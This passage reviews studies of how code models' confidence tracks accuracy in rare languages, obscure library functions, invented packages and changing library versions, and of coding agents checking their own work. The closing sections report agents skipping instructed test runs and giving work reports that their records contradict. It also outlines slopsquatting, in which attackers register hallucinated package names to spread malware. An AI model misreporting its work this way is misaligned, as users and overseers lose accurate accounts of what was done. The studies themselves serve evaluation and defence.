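Stated confidence can stay high even when token probabilities fall. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares the two on the same hard set of ten-choice questions, of which models answered 16% to 29% correctly. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their mean token probability. In the worst cases, the model spread its probability over several options and still reported high confidence. If the same happens in rare languages, token probabilities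 could show uncertainty that stated confidence does not.

It is uncertain whether token probabilities fall in rare languages. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues, 2025) measured the perplexity of 18 models on 2,254 files of human-written code in 14 languages. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so higher values mean less confidence. It was lowest in Java, Go, C# and PHP. Every model had its highest perplexity in Shell, and C was also among the highest despite being very common. Languages with a larger share of the projects in the training data of Meta's open model LLaMA had somewhat lower perplexity, but the correlation (−0.44) wasn't statistically significant with so few languages.

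All 14 languages are fairly common, so the result is weak evidence about Gleam or MoonBit. It also concerns code that people wrote. A model may assign low probabilities to real Gleam and high ones to its own faulty version, because it mostly generates tokens to which it assigns high probability. An evaluator could check this by comparing an open model's perplexity on the two.

Newer studies that compare languages don't show whether confidence falls along with accuracy in the rarest ones. Bouchard and colleagues cover Python, Java and SQL, using different problems for each, and Campos and colleagues report calibration errors for Rust, Lua and Python. None of these languages is as rare as Gleam or MoonBit, where accuracy falls the most.

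### Why wrong code can stay fluent

Much of what a model learns from popular languages carries over to rare ones. *Beyond Language Boundaries* (2025) groups programming languages into families and trains StarCoderBase, an open code model, further on Java or Python. The extra training improved the model's results in Kotlin, Haskell, Swift and AppleScript, and the paper recommends choosing the popular language most closely related to the rare one. Giagnorio and colleagues point out that Gleam and MoonBit also share much of their syntax and semantics with mainstream languages. A model therefore has some justification for confidence when it writes functions, calls and brackets in a new language.

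The shared parts may make up most of the tokens, so one invented name hardly lowers the average probability. Rigid syntax adds to the problem, and Bouchard's group suggests that Java's compulsory class and type declarations make the sampled programs more alike. But fluency has limits. In EsoLang-Bench, Sharma and Chopra found that GPT-5.4's programs in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 mostly parsed but did the wrong thing, while its programs in the three languages with the fewest repositories mostly failed on syntax.

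Errors of meaning are harder to notice, and token probabilities can fail to reveal them even in Python. Rathnasuriya and Yang show two programs that CodeLlama wrote for the same task. One correctly compares every pair of elements in a list, and the other compares only neighbours, yet the two programs have similar average token probabilities. Rarer languages add another source of such errors, because familiar symbols can have a different meaning in them. In Python, "x[-1]" is the last element of a list, but in R it is everything except the first element. A model that used it in R as it would in Python would write valid code that returns the wrong data.

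In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how strong such habits are. They gave 11 models short programs in a simplified version of C, along with formal rules for what each symbol does, and asked for the final values of the variables. In one version, the rules swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" subtracted and "<" meant "greater than". In another, symbols from an ancient Caucasian script replaced the familiar ones but kept their normal meanings. The figures below are for one of the two notations used for the rules.

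| Model | Normal symbols | Unfamiliar symbols | Exchanged meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's version of Llama 70B | 88% | 58% | 2% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 94% | 97% |

Most models did much worse with familiar symbols given new meanings than with symbols they had hardly ever seen. They could interpret the rules, since most matched single rules with descriptions almost perfectly, but they didn't apply a rule when it conflicted with a symbol's usual meaning. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception on these programs, but on long, computer-generated ones its score fell from 69% with normal symbols to 26% with swapped meanings.

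The test doesn't measure confidence, and its models predicted what programs do instead of writing them. Still, it suggests that a rare language can mislead models most where it looks most like a popular one, and that pasting the language's documentation into the prompt may not be enough when the documentation contradicts a pattern the model has already learned.

Training after pretraining may raise a model's confidence even where it doesn't improve accuracy. Huang, Lu and colleagues studied this in human languages in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (EACL 2026). They trained three small open models on instructions in widely used languages, then tested them on the same multiple-choice questions in up to 42 languages. They measured confidence using the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options. In Yoruba, which was absent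 from the instruction data, confidence rose but accuracy hardly changed.

The effect varied by model. Averaged over the 42 languages, one set of instructions raised Gemma2-2B's calibration error from 0.05 to 0.32, but Mistral-7B's only from 0.04 to 0.05. Label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability for tokens other than the correct one, brought Gemma's error back down to 0.04 with almost no loss of accuracy. It also reduced overconfidence in Yoruba, again without any Yoruba training data, so both increases and decreases in confidence seem to carry over between languages.

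Something similar could happen in code if the instruction data are mostly in Python. Instruction tuning made OpenCoder more confident in its failing Python programs, but that experiment didn't include rare languages. The comparison with Yoruba is also imperfect because those models only had to choose an answer, whereas a coding assistant has to write code in Gleam. A direct test would give the same Gleam tasks to an open model before and after instruction tuning and compare the change in its confidence with the change in its pass rate.

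## Invented functions, parameters and packages

When a Python program calls an obscure library, only a few names may be unfamiliar to the assistant, and skill in Python doesn't help it get them right. A useful calibration test would check whether the model's confidence drops at those names specifically.

### Five kinds of error

An assistant can get a library call wrong in at least five ways:

| Error | Example | Usual result |
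|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent package | Installing "@ember/service", which the JavaScript framework Ember ships only inside its main package | Installation fails |
| Nonexistent function | "get_latest_upgrade_details" in a Microsoft cloud library, where the real name is "get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress" | The program stops at that line |
| Wrong parameter | Passing "LifecycleHookToken" to Amazon's "complete_lifecycle_action", which has no such parameter | The library rejects the call |
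| Real but wrong function | "get_application_health" instead of "get_deployed_application_health" | The program may run and return the wrong information |
| Function from another version | "tf.Session", which TensorFlow dropped from its main interface in version 2 | An error, a warning or nothing, depending on the installed version |

### CloudAPIBench

The most direct test of the effect of rarity in libraries is CloudAPIBench, which Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues introduced in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024). It contains 622 short Python tasks that use the cloud services of Amazon (AWS) and Microsoft (Azure). Each task is an unfinished program with imports, variables and a comment describing the next step, such as "Send DTMF tones to the current call". The program stops just before the function call, which the model has to write.

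To measure rarity, the researchers counted how often each function name occurs in The Stack v2, in files that use AWS or Azure. They called a function rare if its name occurred at most 10 times, medium at 11 to 100, and frequent above that. The published percentages are consistent with 267 rare, 150 medium and 205 frequent tasks. Counting names is imprecise, since several cloud services may use the same function name, but it reflects the training data much more closely than counting repositories does.

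Each call was tested against a stub, a dummy function with the same name and parameters as the real one but no content. A call counted as valid if Python could match its arguments to the stub's parameters. This test catches missing and invented parameters without requiring a cloud account. It doesn't check the arguments' values, so a valid call can still delete the wrong message.

| Model | Frequent functions | Medium | Rare |
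|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.2% | 70.0% | 34.8% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.8% | 57.3% | 24.7% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 87.8% | 52.7% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | 79.0% | 22.7% | 5.2% |

Even a model with 1.3 billion parameters was right 79% of the time on frequent functions. The models differ mainly in their accuracy on less common ones. GPT-4o scored 55 points lower on rare functions than on frequent ones, a larger gap than the 46 points between its Python and Racket scores on McEval-Hard, even though every task here is in Python. Its 38.6% on rare functions may still overstate what it had learned, because some rare names, such as "send_dtmf_tones", the right answer to the example above, are easy to guess from the comment.

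Of GPT-4o's wrong calls to rare functions, 53% used a function that doesn't exist, 34% used the right function with wrong arguments, and 13% used a real function that does something else.

A company's internal library is even rarer, since it has no public code. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) tested four small models, now several generations old, on 200 snippets from a project at Huawei. The models invented 13% of the calls to outside libraries and 85% of the calls to the project's own functions. A model has no information about such functions unless someone puts it in the prompt.

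### Confidence at the function name

Jain and colleagues also recorded the probability of every token in the function names the models wrote, and used the lowest one as the model's confidence in the call. Across several models, calls with higher confidence were more often valid, and the researchers describe the score as well calibrated. A low score was therefore a sign that a call might be invalid, but the generated code did not show the score.

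This partly answers a question left open for rare languages: whether a model gives high probability to its own mistakes. The model generally gave incorrect function names lower probability than correct ones. This result can be consistent with the nearly uninformative whole-program scores in some of Rathnasuriya and Yang's tests, for three reasons.

Averaging token probabilities over a whole program hides a doubtful function name, while the lowest probability in the program may belong to a harmless token. Jain's group avoided both problems by scoring only the function name and leaving out the arguments. An argument such as a storage folder's name can be anything, so a low probability there is weak evidence that the model doesn't know the library.

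A function call usually has only one right name, so a model that spreads its probability over several names is probably uncertain which is right. At the start of a whole program, a similar spread may only mean that there are several good ways to begin.

The validity of a single call is also a narrower outcome than passing tests, because it depends almost entirely on the name and the parameters. A program can fail its tests because its plan is wrong, even if every name in it is correct and the model's confidence in each was high.

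A weakness of this result is that it pools frequent and rare functions. Based on the published figures, a score based only on whether a function was frequent, medium or rare would already rank GPT-4o's calls with an AUROC of 0.79. Part of the relation between confidence and validity may therefore arise because the model's confidence is lower for rare functions in general. A developer who uses only rare functions needs to know how well confidence separates valid from invalid calls among those functions.

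### Looking up documentation only when needed

Even so, the score was good enough to decide when a model needs help. Jain's group combined it with an index of all AWS and Azure functions:

1. The model writes a first version of the call.
2. A program looks up the function name in the index. If the name is missing, it goes straight to step 4.
3. If the name exists, the program finds the lowest token probability within it. At 0.8 or above, it keeps the call and stops.
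4. The program searches the documentation for the name the model wrote. It puts the best match at the top of the prompt, with a short description and the required and optional parameters.
5. The model writes the call again.

To imitate an imperfect search engine, the researchers made the search return the right page only half the time. The table shows GPT-4o's valid calls:

| Documentation | Frequent | Medium | Rare | All tasks |
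|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% | 66.4% |
| Always | 54.6% | 53.3% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Only when needed | 94.1% | 82.0% | 55.4% | 74.6% |

With documentation in every prompt, GPT-4o made 25 more valid calls to rare functions, but 80 fewer to frequent functions and 38 fewer to medium-frequency ones. It often chose the right function without documentation but abandoned it when the prompt included a page about a different one. The selective method provided documentation for 3% of the frequent functions and 51% of the rare ones. Even for rare functions, this worked better than always providing documentation, presumably because it left most of GPT-4o's correct first answers unchanged.

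A better search engine reduces this problem. For StarCoder2-3B, a small model the researchers used to test the variants, constant lookup stopped worsening results for frequent functions once the search was right more than about 80% of the time. When the search always found the right page, the function's name alone raised valid calls from 42% to 53%, and adding the list of parameters raised them to 87%. The full documentation reached 89% but used 13 times as many tokens.

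The index can't detect a real but wrong function or a wrong parameter, so the method also uses confidence. The two checks together still miss some errors. GPT-4o got 164 rare calls wrong on its first attempt, but the method looked up documentation for only 135, so at least 29 wrong calls used a real function name with a confidence of 0.8 or more.

The researchers found the best threshold for StarCoder2-3B, between about 0.7 and 0.8, on the same tasks they used for the final results. Five other models gained 7 to 16 points overall with a threshold of 0.8, so the exact value doesn't seem critical for cloud functions, though it may need adjusting for another library. If the vendor hides token probabilities, a team can use only the index. With the index alone, 36% of StarCoder2-3B's calls to rare functions were valid, compared with 12% without documentation and 46% with constant lookup.

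### What static analysis catches

Looking up a name in an index is a simple form of static analysis, which means checking code without running it. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) tested more thorough tools on Python programs from six models, mostly older ones such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. Two of the tools, Mypy and Pyright, are common type checkers, which work out what kind of value each variable holds and compare every call with the library's declared parameters. The third was a grammar the researchers generated from the libraries' documentation.

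The tools flagged between 14% and 85% of the library inventions, depending on the model and the set of tasks. The researchers examined 600 failures by hand and found that many of the warnings were given for the wrong reason. On DS-1000, a set of data science tasks, the type checkers flagged 57% of the sampled failures but only 38% for the right reason. On BigCodeBench, the figures were 23% and 10%. The researchers estimate that even much better static tools could catch no more than 77% on DS-1000 and 48.5% on BigCodeBench.

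Missing packages and wrong imports are the easiest errors to catch, because a tool only needs a list of what exists. Errors that depend on the data are much harder to catch. For example, one program passed a list of pairs to NumPy's "random.choice", which picks items from a one-dimensional list. The type checkers missed the error because NumPy's declarations don't give the number of dimensions.

The 48.5% figure may be too pessimistic for true inventions. The study counts a program as containing an invention if it stops with any of four Python error types, but over 30% of the sampled failures on BigCodeBench came from unclear tasks or faulty tests. Some tasks, for example, called for a "dataset" without specifying a table or an array. Programs that fail for these reasons may contain no invention for a tool to find.

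A warning also doesn't provide the correct code. When o3-mini repaired GPT-4's DS-1000 programs using Pyright's messages, the share that ran without an error rose from 77% to 82%, but the share that passed their tests rose only from 47.7% to 48.7%.

The grammar can also block inventions while the model is writing, by ruling out tokens that would lead to an unknown name. This reduced the share of DS-1000 answers containing inventions from 10% to 7% for Granite 3B, a small open model from IBM, but its pass rate fell from 8.9% to 6.5%. In one case, a model asked to draw a horizontal chart used a parameter that doesn't exist, which would have stopped the program. Under the grammar, it used only real parameters, but the chart still wasn't horizontal, and the developer would have to notice the error without a crash to reveal it.

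### Invented packages

Package names are easier to check than functions because public registries list them all (PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript and crates.io for Rust). In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models the same 40,000 or so programming questions in April 2026. In November he checked the packages they mentioned against the live registries, counting a name as invented if it didn't exist when the model wrote it.

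| Model | Invented, Python | Invented, JavaScript | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% |

The questions come from a study of 2024 models by Joseph Spracklen and colleagues, who found average rates of invented packages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Churilov's rates are slightly lower than that commercial average, but he used a stricter definition. In Python, the name in an import statement can differ from the package's name, so correct code can appear to use a package that doesn't exist. Churilov removed the cases he could identify. With a method close to the original, the five models he tested would have scored 4.6% to 6.1%, so there is no clear sign that commercial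 models have improved.

DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, does about as well as the others, so the gap between the best open and commercial models has closed. Small open models still do badly. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, by asking them to recommend packages for 1,000 tasks in each of four languages. On average, of the packages they recommended, the models invented 22% in Python, 23% in JavaScript, 35% in Ruby and 38% in Rust. In the three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model's overall rate was about 20 percentage points lower.

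The order of the languages suggests that rarity matters, but other results are less clear. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) tested earlier models and found about the same average rate in Rust as in Python, and a lower rate in JavaScript. All of Churilov's models also did worse in Python than in JavaScript, although both languages have enormous amounts of public code. He suggests that Python's package names are harder to guess because they mix several styles.

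Rates also depend heavily on what a study counts. Modules such as "os" and "math" come with Python and aren't on PyPI, and Djire's group found that counting them as invented would add 7.6 percentage points to the Python rate. A similar problem probably affects the largest study of Rust, *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026). It collected 48,494 references to crates, Rust's packages, from programs by six models and reports that 22% were invented, ranging from 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 27% for Claude 4 Opus.

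By the study's own count, 45% of the invented crates are parts of Rust's standard library that the program refers to as if they were crates. Many of the others don't look like invented crates either. The study's parser treats the word before a double colon as a crate name, but Rust programs also put types there, as in "ServiceBuilder::new()", which is correct once the program has imported the type. "Servicebuilder" and "httpresponse" are among the study's examples of invented crates. Five of the ten most frequent inventions, including "thashset" and "ttcplistener", look like standard Rust types with a stray "t" in front, perhaps left over from a tab character.

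If the parser caused many of these cases, the true rate is well below 22%. This would also explain why the rate hardly varied with model size, from 20.4% for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to 20.1% for one with 32 billion. Zheng and colleagues suggest instead that the models had seen too little Rust for their size to matter.

Documentation lookup also gave mixed results for packages. When Djire's group added five search results from the package registry to every prompt, the average rate of invented packages fell from 38% to 13% in Rust and from 35% to 12% in Ruby, but rose from 23% to 36% in JavaScript. In Zheng's tests, a similar method changed the Rust rate by at most 2 points, as one would expect if the parser produced many of the errors.

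Djire and colleagues also tried nudging, in which a second model chooses the next words whenever the first model's most likely token has a probability below 0.4. In JavaScript, this cut the rate for Llama-8B from 24.5% to 12.7% but raised it for DeepSeek-6.7B from 10.2% to 32.0%. A low probability may show where a model needs help, but nudging only works if the second model chooses better words.

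Developers can also cause inventions by getting a package's name wrong. When the prompts contained made-up package names, 81% to 95% of the Ruby packages that the small models recommended didn't exist. It can therefore help to look up a half-remembered library name before mentioning it to an assistant.

### When attackers register the names

An invented package normally causes only a failed installation. It becomes dangerous if an attacker registers the name first, which is called slopsquatting. The attacker asks models many programming questions, collects the names of the packages they invent and uploads malware under those names. A developer who later follows the same suggestion installs the malware. Churilov estimates that the questions would cost about $1,160 in model fees, and registration is free.

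Models often invent the same names, which makes the attack easier. All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names, so one malicious package could reach users of several assistants. He doesn't reveal which of these names an outsider could still register, although an earlier list was accidentally public for about six months.

That accident let Churilov test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. Of the 104 shared names, one was registered within about six months, compared with 24 of 2,178 other invented names. Both rates are about 1%, but the test was so small that it could reliably detect only a rise to about 10%. At least one of the 25 new packages contained malware, and Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most others. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had already removed as malware.

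Checking that a package exists does not protect the developer once an attacker has registered its name. An index lookup like the one in CloudAPIBench would then treat the malicious package as valid. The developer also has to check who published the package, when, and whether other projects use it.

Rust offers slightly more protection because naming a crate in the source code doesn't trigger a download. The developer first has to add the crate to a separate file, Cargo.toml. But the crate can then run its own code while the program is being compiled.

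### New and changed library versions

Even a very popular library has rare functions, because almost no public code uses a new release at first. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) followed three major scientific Python libraries (PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy) through 29 releases. It compared unchanged functions with functions that the developers added, removed or changed. The models had to complete calls in real code, name functions from a description, and recall their parameters.

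GPT-5.5 scored 92% on unchanged functions and 86% on changed ones. Sonnet 4.6 scored 89% and 82%, and Qwen3.5, a large open model, scored 80% and 69%. The gap was small in old releases and largest in the newest. Telling the models which version to use made no difference. Describing what the missing function does, without naming it, added 10 to 20 points. Cipollone and colleagues count this as a benefit of documentation, but part of the gain probably comes from telling the model what the next line is for.

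When the models chose a wrong function, it often existed in the requested version. Functions from other versions were very rare. The researchers think models fall back on common functions that work in nearly every version. Such code passes static checks and runs, so nothing prompts the developer or the assistant to open the documentation. But the score requires an exact match with the original name, so some of these "wrong" functions may have worked just as well.

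Outdated knowledge was more visible in parameters. When models were asked to list all the parameters of a function, typically 6% to 14% of their answers belonged to a different version, and 7% to 42% had never appeared in any version, depending on the model and library.

The study didn't measure confidence, and the results from CloudAPIBench may not carry over to renamed parameters. When a function is rare, the training data contains few examples of its name, so the model's probabilities are spread over many possible names. A renamed parameter appears under its old name in years of training code, and the model may give that name a high probability. Checking against an index of the installed version would catch the old name, but a confidence threshold might not.

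Smaller libraries can change much more between versions. *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (Rasyidi and Faiz, 2026) tested 17 models on 50 tasks in Qiskit, a library for programming quantum computers, and asked for code for three versions. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 72% of attempts for version 0.43, 43% for version 1.3 and 85% for version 2.0. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 69%, 27% and 70%.

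The benchmark fails any program that triggers a warning about an outdated function, even if the program otherwise works, so the low scores for version 1.3 don't mean that most of the code was broken. Such warnings were common among the stronger models. The weaker models failed more often because they imported things that don't exist. The high scores may overstate how well the code works, because many tests check only that the program returns the right type of object.

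GPT-5.4 also tended not to write code for the requested version. In a separate test using OpenAI's Codex tool, 25% of the programs it wrote for version 1.3 passed in that version, but 69% of the same programs passed in version 2.0. When Rasyidi and Faiz gave the models the error message and notes on what had changed, the models repaired between 19% and 59% of the programs that had stopped working in a newer version. Several strong models repaired every program that had to move to version 2.0, but some repaired almost none of those that had to move to version 1.3.

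Current models have probably narrowed the version gap, though the older tests are hard to compare with newer ones. According to *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), GPT-4o solved 39.9% of the 116 version-specific Python tasks in GitChameleon when given ten attempts at each. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) reports that the best models scored 48% to 51% on a later edition. In LibEvoBench, which gave every model the same test, newer GPT models invented fewer functions, and GPT-5.4 had the most even results across library releases. Larger Qwen models did better overall, but their scores fell just as fast towards the newest releases. Letting three of the models reason before answering also raised their scores without reducing the decline.

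None of these newer tests sorts functions by how often they occur in public code, so they don't measure how much of GPT-4o's 55-point gap between frequent and rare functions remains. An evaluator could find out by running CloudAPIBench on a current model. Its tasks date from 2024 and may now be in the training data, so the test should also include functions that Amazon and Microsoft have added since then.

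## Agents that compile, run and check their own code

An agent can settle some doubts about a function or parameter by trying it. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes the usual loop. The model reads the task and a record of the work so far, then requests a tool, such as a compiler, a test runner or a documentation search. The agent software runs the tool and adds its output to the record. The loop repeats until the model decides the task is complete, so an overconfident model may stop too early.

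### What running the code reveals

A compiler usually rejects a call to a function that doesn't exist at once, while an interpreter stops when it reaches the call. In *Generative Compilation* (2026), sending compiler errors back to the model cut the average share of programs that didn't compile from 65.9% to 20.7%. Checking the code while the model was still writing it cut the share to 13.1%.

A program can compile without doing what the developer wanted, and repairing code until it compiles makes compilation a weaker sign of success. Suppose an assistant writes 100 programs in a rare language, of which 40 compile and 30 of those work. A program that compiles has a 75% chance of working. An agent then repairs the other 60 until they compile, and 24 of them work. The number of working programs rises from 30 to 54, but a program that compiles now has only a 54% chance of working. Since all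 100 compile, a developer can no longer use compilation to choose between them. Repairing code until it passes tests the agent can see makes those tests weaker evidence in the same way, so an evaluator also needs tests hidden from the agent.

*To Run or Not to Run* (2026) studied agents that repair programs and found that 15% to 34% of the feedback from checking their repairs consisted of errors in the environment rather than the code. Letting agents run code without limit brought almost no benefit.

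Agents also skip checks. In *Trellis* (2026), 17% to 38% of the attempts that ended with compiler errors had an error in a file that the agent never compiled after introducing the error. On Wu and colleagues' contest problems, 44 of Gemma 4's runs produced a correct program but no test result showing that it passed all the tests. In 43 of those runs, the model never ran the test script, although the prompt included an instruction to run it.

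### Weaker feedback in rare languages

Error messages help only if the model can interpret them. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) notes that a compiler error can be misleading about the real cause, and *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that highlighting an error helps little without context for fixing it. Both problems are probably worse in a young language, where the messages may be less polished and the model has seen fewer examples of how people fixed the errors.

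Wu's group found that Gemma got stuck on 71% of the OCaml problems and 15% of the Python ones, repeatedly revising its code without changing any test result. GPT-5.5 did much better, but about 10% of its steps in OCaml involved confusion about files, build tools or test output, compared with at most 1% in the other languages. The researchers had already set up the OCaml build system, which a developer starting a new project may not have done. Sharma and colleagues found that in esoteric languages, extra interpreter runs helped only agents that could already use the results.

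A project in a rare language may also have few tests, so the agent has to write its own. According to *SWE-Cycle* (2026), the strongest models wrote tests about as well in a multilingual set of projects as in Python, but outside Python, weaker models had trouble writing tests that distinguish correct code from incorrect code. Test writing is hard even in common languages. In *OmniCode* (2026), SWE-Agent succeeded at 14% of test-writing tasks in Python, 12% in C++ and 5% in Java, though the margins of error overlap.

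Tests are still good at catching habits from another language if the expected answer comes from the task. If an agent writes "x[-1]" in R to get the last element of a list, a test that expects 3 from the list 1, 2, 3 will fail. But if the agent runs its program first and copies the output into the test as the expected answer, the test will pass despite the mistake.

Some agents avoid the rare language while they work out a solution. GPT-5.5 ran Python code on 27% of Wu's OCaml problems. On one of the OCaml problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored in Python for 23 turns, then wrote an OCaml program that passed all 42 tests on the first attempt. A Python prototype checks the algorithm, but the OCaml version still needs its own tests.

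### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested whether models can predict the success of agents built on them. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of demanding changes to existing software projects that on average involve 107 lines in four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks. Separate agents using the same model then estimated the chance of success at different stages:

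- **Before the work**, the estimating agent saw the task and the project's code.
- **During the work**, it saw the record of the attempt after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- **After the work**, it saw the finished patch, meaning the set of changes, and could explore the changed code.

In a variant of the last stage, the prompt told the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
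|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models were badly overconfident before and after attempting the tasks. Estimates made beforehand separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, even though the agents had less information. With only 100 tasks, the differences aren't statistically significant. Claude's AUROC, for example, had a 95% interval of 0.49 to 0.78 before the attempt and 0.42 to 0.67 after it.

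One task shows how seeing a patch might make an estimate worse. The task was to add a dark-mode option to qutebrowser, a web browser built on Google's Chromium. An agent asked before the work began gave a 45% chance of success and said the biggest risk was getting the exact Chromium setting right without a reference. An agent shown a plausible patch gave 82% and wrote that the logic seemed sound, without mentioning the setting. The patch failed. The study doesn't report whether the setting was the cause, but models often get this kind of detail wrong in rare libraries.

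*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' estimates exceeded their success rates, and it suggests that an agent committed to an action tends to justify it. That tendency can't fully explain the results here, because a fresh agent reviewed each patch. The models also didn't consistently prefer their own work. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

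Confidence fell during the work whether or not the attempt went on to succeed. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its true success rate of 27%. By then its estimates had an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than chance at predicting which attempts would fail. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on attempts that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points). A rule that stopped an agent when its confidence dropped would have cancelled many attempts that went on to succeed.

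The estimating agents could read files but not run code or tests, so the experiment measures how well models judge code by reading it. Their estimates might improve if they could run the code.

### Asking the agent to look for bugs

The bug-finding prompt lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points. The model might have lowered every estimate by the same amount, which would bring the average closer to the truth but wouldn't help identify the bad patches. Or it might have lowered its estimates more for failing patches, which would make them easier to tell from working ones.

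The prompt lowered GPT's confidence estimates almost uniformly, by 11 points for working patches and 12 for failing ones, and didn't improve its AUROC. Adjusting the original estimates to match past results calibrated them better than the prompt did. A uniform shift also can't correct an agent that is overconfident in Gleam but calibrated in Python, because it lowers confidence in both.

Claude's estimates fell by 8 points for working patches and 16 for failing ones. Since 73% of its patches failed, the average drop was about 14 points, of which 8 were a uniform shift and 6 came from extra doubt about failing patches. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 and 18 points, so about 5 points of its average drop were a uniform shift and 10 came from extra doubt about failing patches. For both models, the extra doubt could still be due to chance (p = 0.09 for Claude and 0.18 for Gemini).

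In one case, the prompt to look for bugs clearly led to a better review. A patch for the website Open Library added an identifier to the list of fields to fetch, and the standard reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs found that a later function would leave the identifier out of the response, and gave the patch a 25% chance. The patch failed. Reviews with this prompt cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for standard reviews.

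Asking several models for a second opinion may not help much. For 87% of the tasks, all three models agreed beforehand on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Retrying when the model is uncertain

If an uncertainty score can identify bad code, an assistant could use it to decide when to try again. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* tested this with three small models on Python problems from HumanEval and BigCodeBench. A classifier estimated the model's uncertainty from its hidden states, and the model wrote a new program if the uncertainty was above a threshold. In a second version, the model tried again until the program passed its tests. Both versions allowed up to five attempts.

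| Problems | Model | First answer | Retry while uncertain | Retry until tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (31) | Llama 3.2 3B | 39% | 29% | 45% |
| HumanEval (31) | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 81% | 77% | 87% |
| HumanEval (31) | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 61% | 58% | 87% |
| BigCodeBench (155) | Llama 3.2 3B | 27% | 24% | 37% |
| BigCodeBench (155) | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 30% | 26% | 37% |
| BigCodeBench (155) | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 18% | 24% | 38% |

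Retrying while the uncertainty score was high lowered accuracy in five of the six settings. The first answer used the most probable token at each step, whereas the retries chose tokens with some randomness. The score was only weakly related to correctness, so it often triggered a retry when the first program was right, and the new program could be worse.

The evidence that such retries do harm is weaker than it looks from the table. With 31 problems, each problem is worth 3.2 points, so two of the HumanEval losses are a single problem each. Over all six settings, 172 of 558 first answers worked, compared with 165 after retries triggered by uncertainty, so it is safer to conclude only that these retries didn't help.

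Retrying until the tests passed raised the total to 242, but the study used the same tests to trigger retries and to score the result. Retries could therefore never replace a correct program with a wrong one, so the gains show what is possible with perfect tests. The gains should be smaller for an agent that writes its own tests in a rare language.

Even perfect tests help little if the model hardly knows the language. If each attempt has a 20% chance of working, at least one of five independent attempts will work 67% of the time. If each has a 1% chance, as GPT-4o had in Gleam, the figure is 5%. New information, such as a compiler message or a page of documentation, then helps the agent more than another attempt.

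### Claims that the agent's records contradict

Agents that can run their code still make false claims about it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* examined 435 reports from real sessions and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or didn't support. Often the agent had run a real check but claimed more than the check showed. One agent tested a plugin with a simulated client, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung when used with the real program.

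Asking the agent to check again may not be enough. In a session from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked an agent to verify every part of a task. The agent said that it had run checks and that all ten items were complete. When the developer tried the feature, it failed because a database column was missing.

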